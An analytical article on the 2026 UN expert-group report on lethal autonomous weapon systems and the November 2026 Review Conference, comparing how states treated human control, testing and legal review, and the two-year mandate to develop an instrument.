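On the last evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) therefore dates the report to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

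The report contains the group's first agreed characterisation of these weapons. According to United Nations transcripts, the chair explained hours before adoption that the group understood it to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. On this understanding, the characterisation still covers a weapon for which people chose a class of targets if the weapon itself selects which members of that class to attack. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is one that the people behind the attack have identified, such as a particular formation.

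The American directive on autonomous weapons defines them in almost the same way. On the chair's reading, Harpy clearly falls within the characterisation. A loitering munition with an unused autonomous mode, such as the Kargu-2 as its maker once advertised it, would seem to as well. Governments can therefore no longer postpone the argument about control by saying that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is. Türkiye insisted, however, that the characterisation was only descriptive and that the group might later revise it.

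According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Italy described this control as "exercised directly or indirectly". Indirect control could plausibly include preset limits, tested software, and a commander's decision to launch. This reading would fit McFarland's view that instructions written in advance are a form of human control, but it would worry anyone who thinks an operator should be able to see the weapon's surroundings while it operates.

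Just before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Taken literally, this is reasonable, since constant direct control would be impossible for a ship's missile defence under mass attack. The statement does not settle whether an operator should watch a munition that is searching for vehicles near a town.

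Russia left states even more discretion. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with the law of war, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods themselves. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to have large humanitarian advantages. A shared requirement of control has little effect if each state decides what control means for its own weapons. Panama complained that the report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Such guidance would have limited this discretion.

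The United States was more positive about the result than the campaigners were. Its delegate called the paragraphs on control and human judgement "critical advances in our collective thinking". According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the Americans had mainly asked the group during the negotiations to state existing law accurately and to mark anything that was not law. This is sensible in a text for countries with different treaty obligations, but it also tends to weaken new ideas about testing, because existing law contains almost nothing specific about how to test a weapon.

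The table compares the December draft with what participants and campaigners said about the adopted report.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, by their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Needed for lawful use | Required, whether direct or indirect |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that the people who command and operate it understand it | A requirement that people can understand its use and effects |
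| Tests | States should conduct them, with realistic simulations | Technical characteristics of tests still to be worked out |
| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | No agreement on when and how to review changes |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account at these stages | No references to these stages |
| Ethics | States should give ethical considerations due regard | No reference |

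Small wording changes in this table could matter a good deal in an army. The chair explained on 3 September that he had changed the wording on understanding because it is difficult to ensure that people understand something. The new wording requires only that the weapon's effects "can be understood". A force could meet that standard with a clear manual that the commander has never read, whereas the December wording would have required someone to train him.

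The missing references to design and development affect testing more than operator control, because rules that apply only to use come too late to change what engineers have built into a weapon. However, the chair said the report's risk measures apply at various stages of a weapon's life, so the omission may matter less than Human Rights Watch implies.

At the preparatory meeting, France gave the most precise list of what was missing: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, and the practical side of accountability. The United States agreed that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Governments that update a munition's software every month therefore have no common answer on whether each update needs a new review, a question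 lawyers already dispute.

Austria said a few delegations had introduced some of the fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria and Switzerland regretted what the group had lost but accepted the report as a basis for the next stage. The report is not binding, as the Turkish delegate stressed. Even so, the group's ranking of the two means of control seems to have held. Governments kept the requirement of human control by leaving its forms open, and they gave up much of the detail on testing. Cummings had called in 2019 for certification to international standards, but the 2026 elements provide no such standard.

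### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts could only make recommendations, so they asked the Review Conference, which the convention's members hold every five years, to endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Governments disagreed about how to proceed. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press. The three campaign groups wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. Switzerland also preferred a binding agreement but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. India asked for enough time to deliberate and warned against rules that would stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

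The American plan was the most detailed about method. The United States suggested a mandate of several years with more meetings, smaller groups for particular legal or technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law of war to these weapons. A small group of engineers and lawyers would probably make more progress on representative testing than 128 delegations negotiating wording, though critics may suspect the plan is a way to delay, and the United States did oppose a binding agreement in November. Britain had also said in September that exchanges of practice could build confidence in the standard of legal reviews. Most states now keep their reviews secret.

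The conference opened on 16 November and was due to close on 20 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that it ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, when delegates had spent much of the night on a few words, and that some formal sessions had earlier been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

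Under the new mandate, the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss president of the conference, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate.

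Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because the members had at least committed to producing something. She conceded that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but insisted that one was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It still wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse, which seems a fair summary for anyone who had feared that the talks would end.

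Many states support going further, though the published counts measure different things. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or 55 percent of its membership. In November about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The ICRC cited 163 states that supported an October call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Any of these totals might carry a vote in a body that decides by majority, but in Geneva they were not enough to overcome opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

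The choice between "must test" and "should test" will matter more if the instrument is a binding protocol, because it could then decide whether a government had broken its obligations. A non-binding text would work mainly through example, and armies that already test carefully would be the most likely to follow it. It could still be useful if it described a representative test or a proper review of an update in enough detail for a ministry to copy.

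Some observers and former military officials already think states should prepare to take the subject outside the convention, InfoCom reported. A group of willing governments could agree on a minimum veto rate for supervised weapons, or agree to require new tests after each substantial update, without waiting for Russia or the United States. They could apply these rules to the weapons they buy as well as those they build, and manufacturers that wanted their orders would have to supply evidence that their weapons met the rules. Armies that refused to join would still decide for themselves how much testing and control their weapons need.
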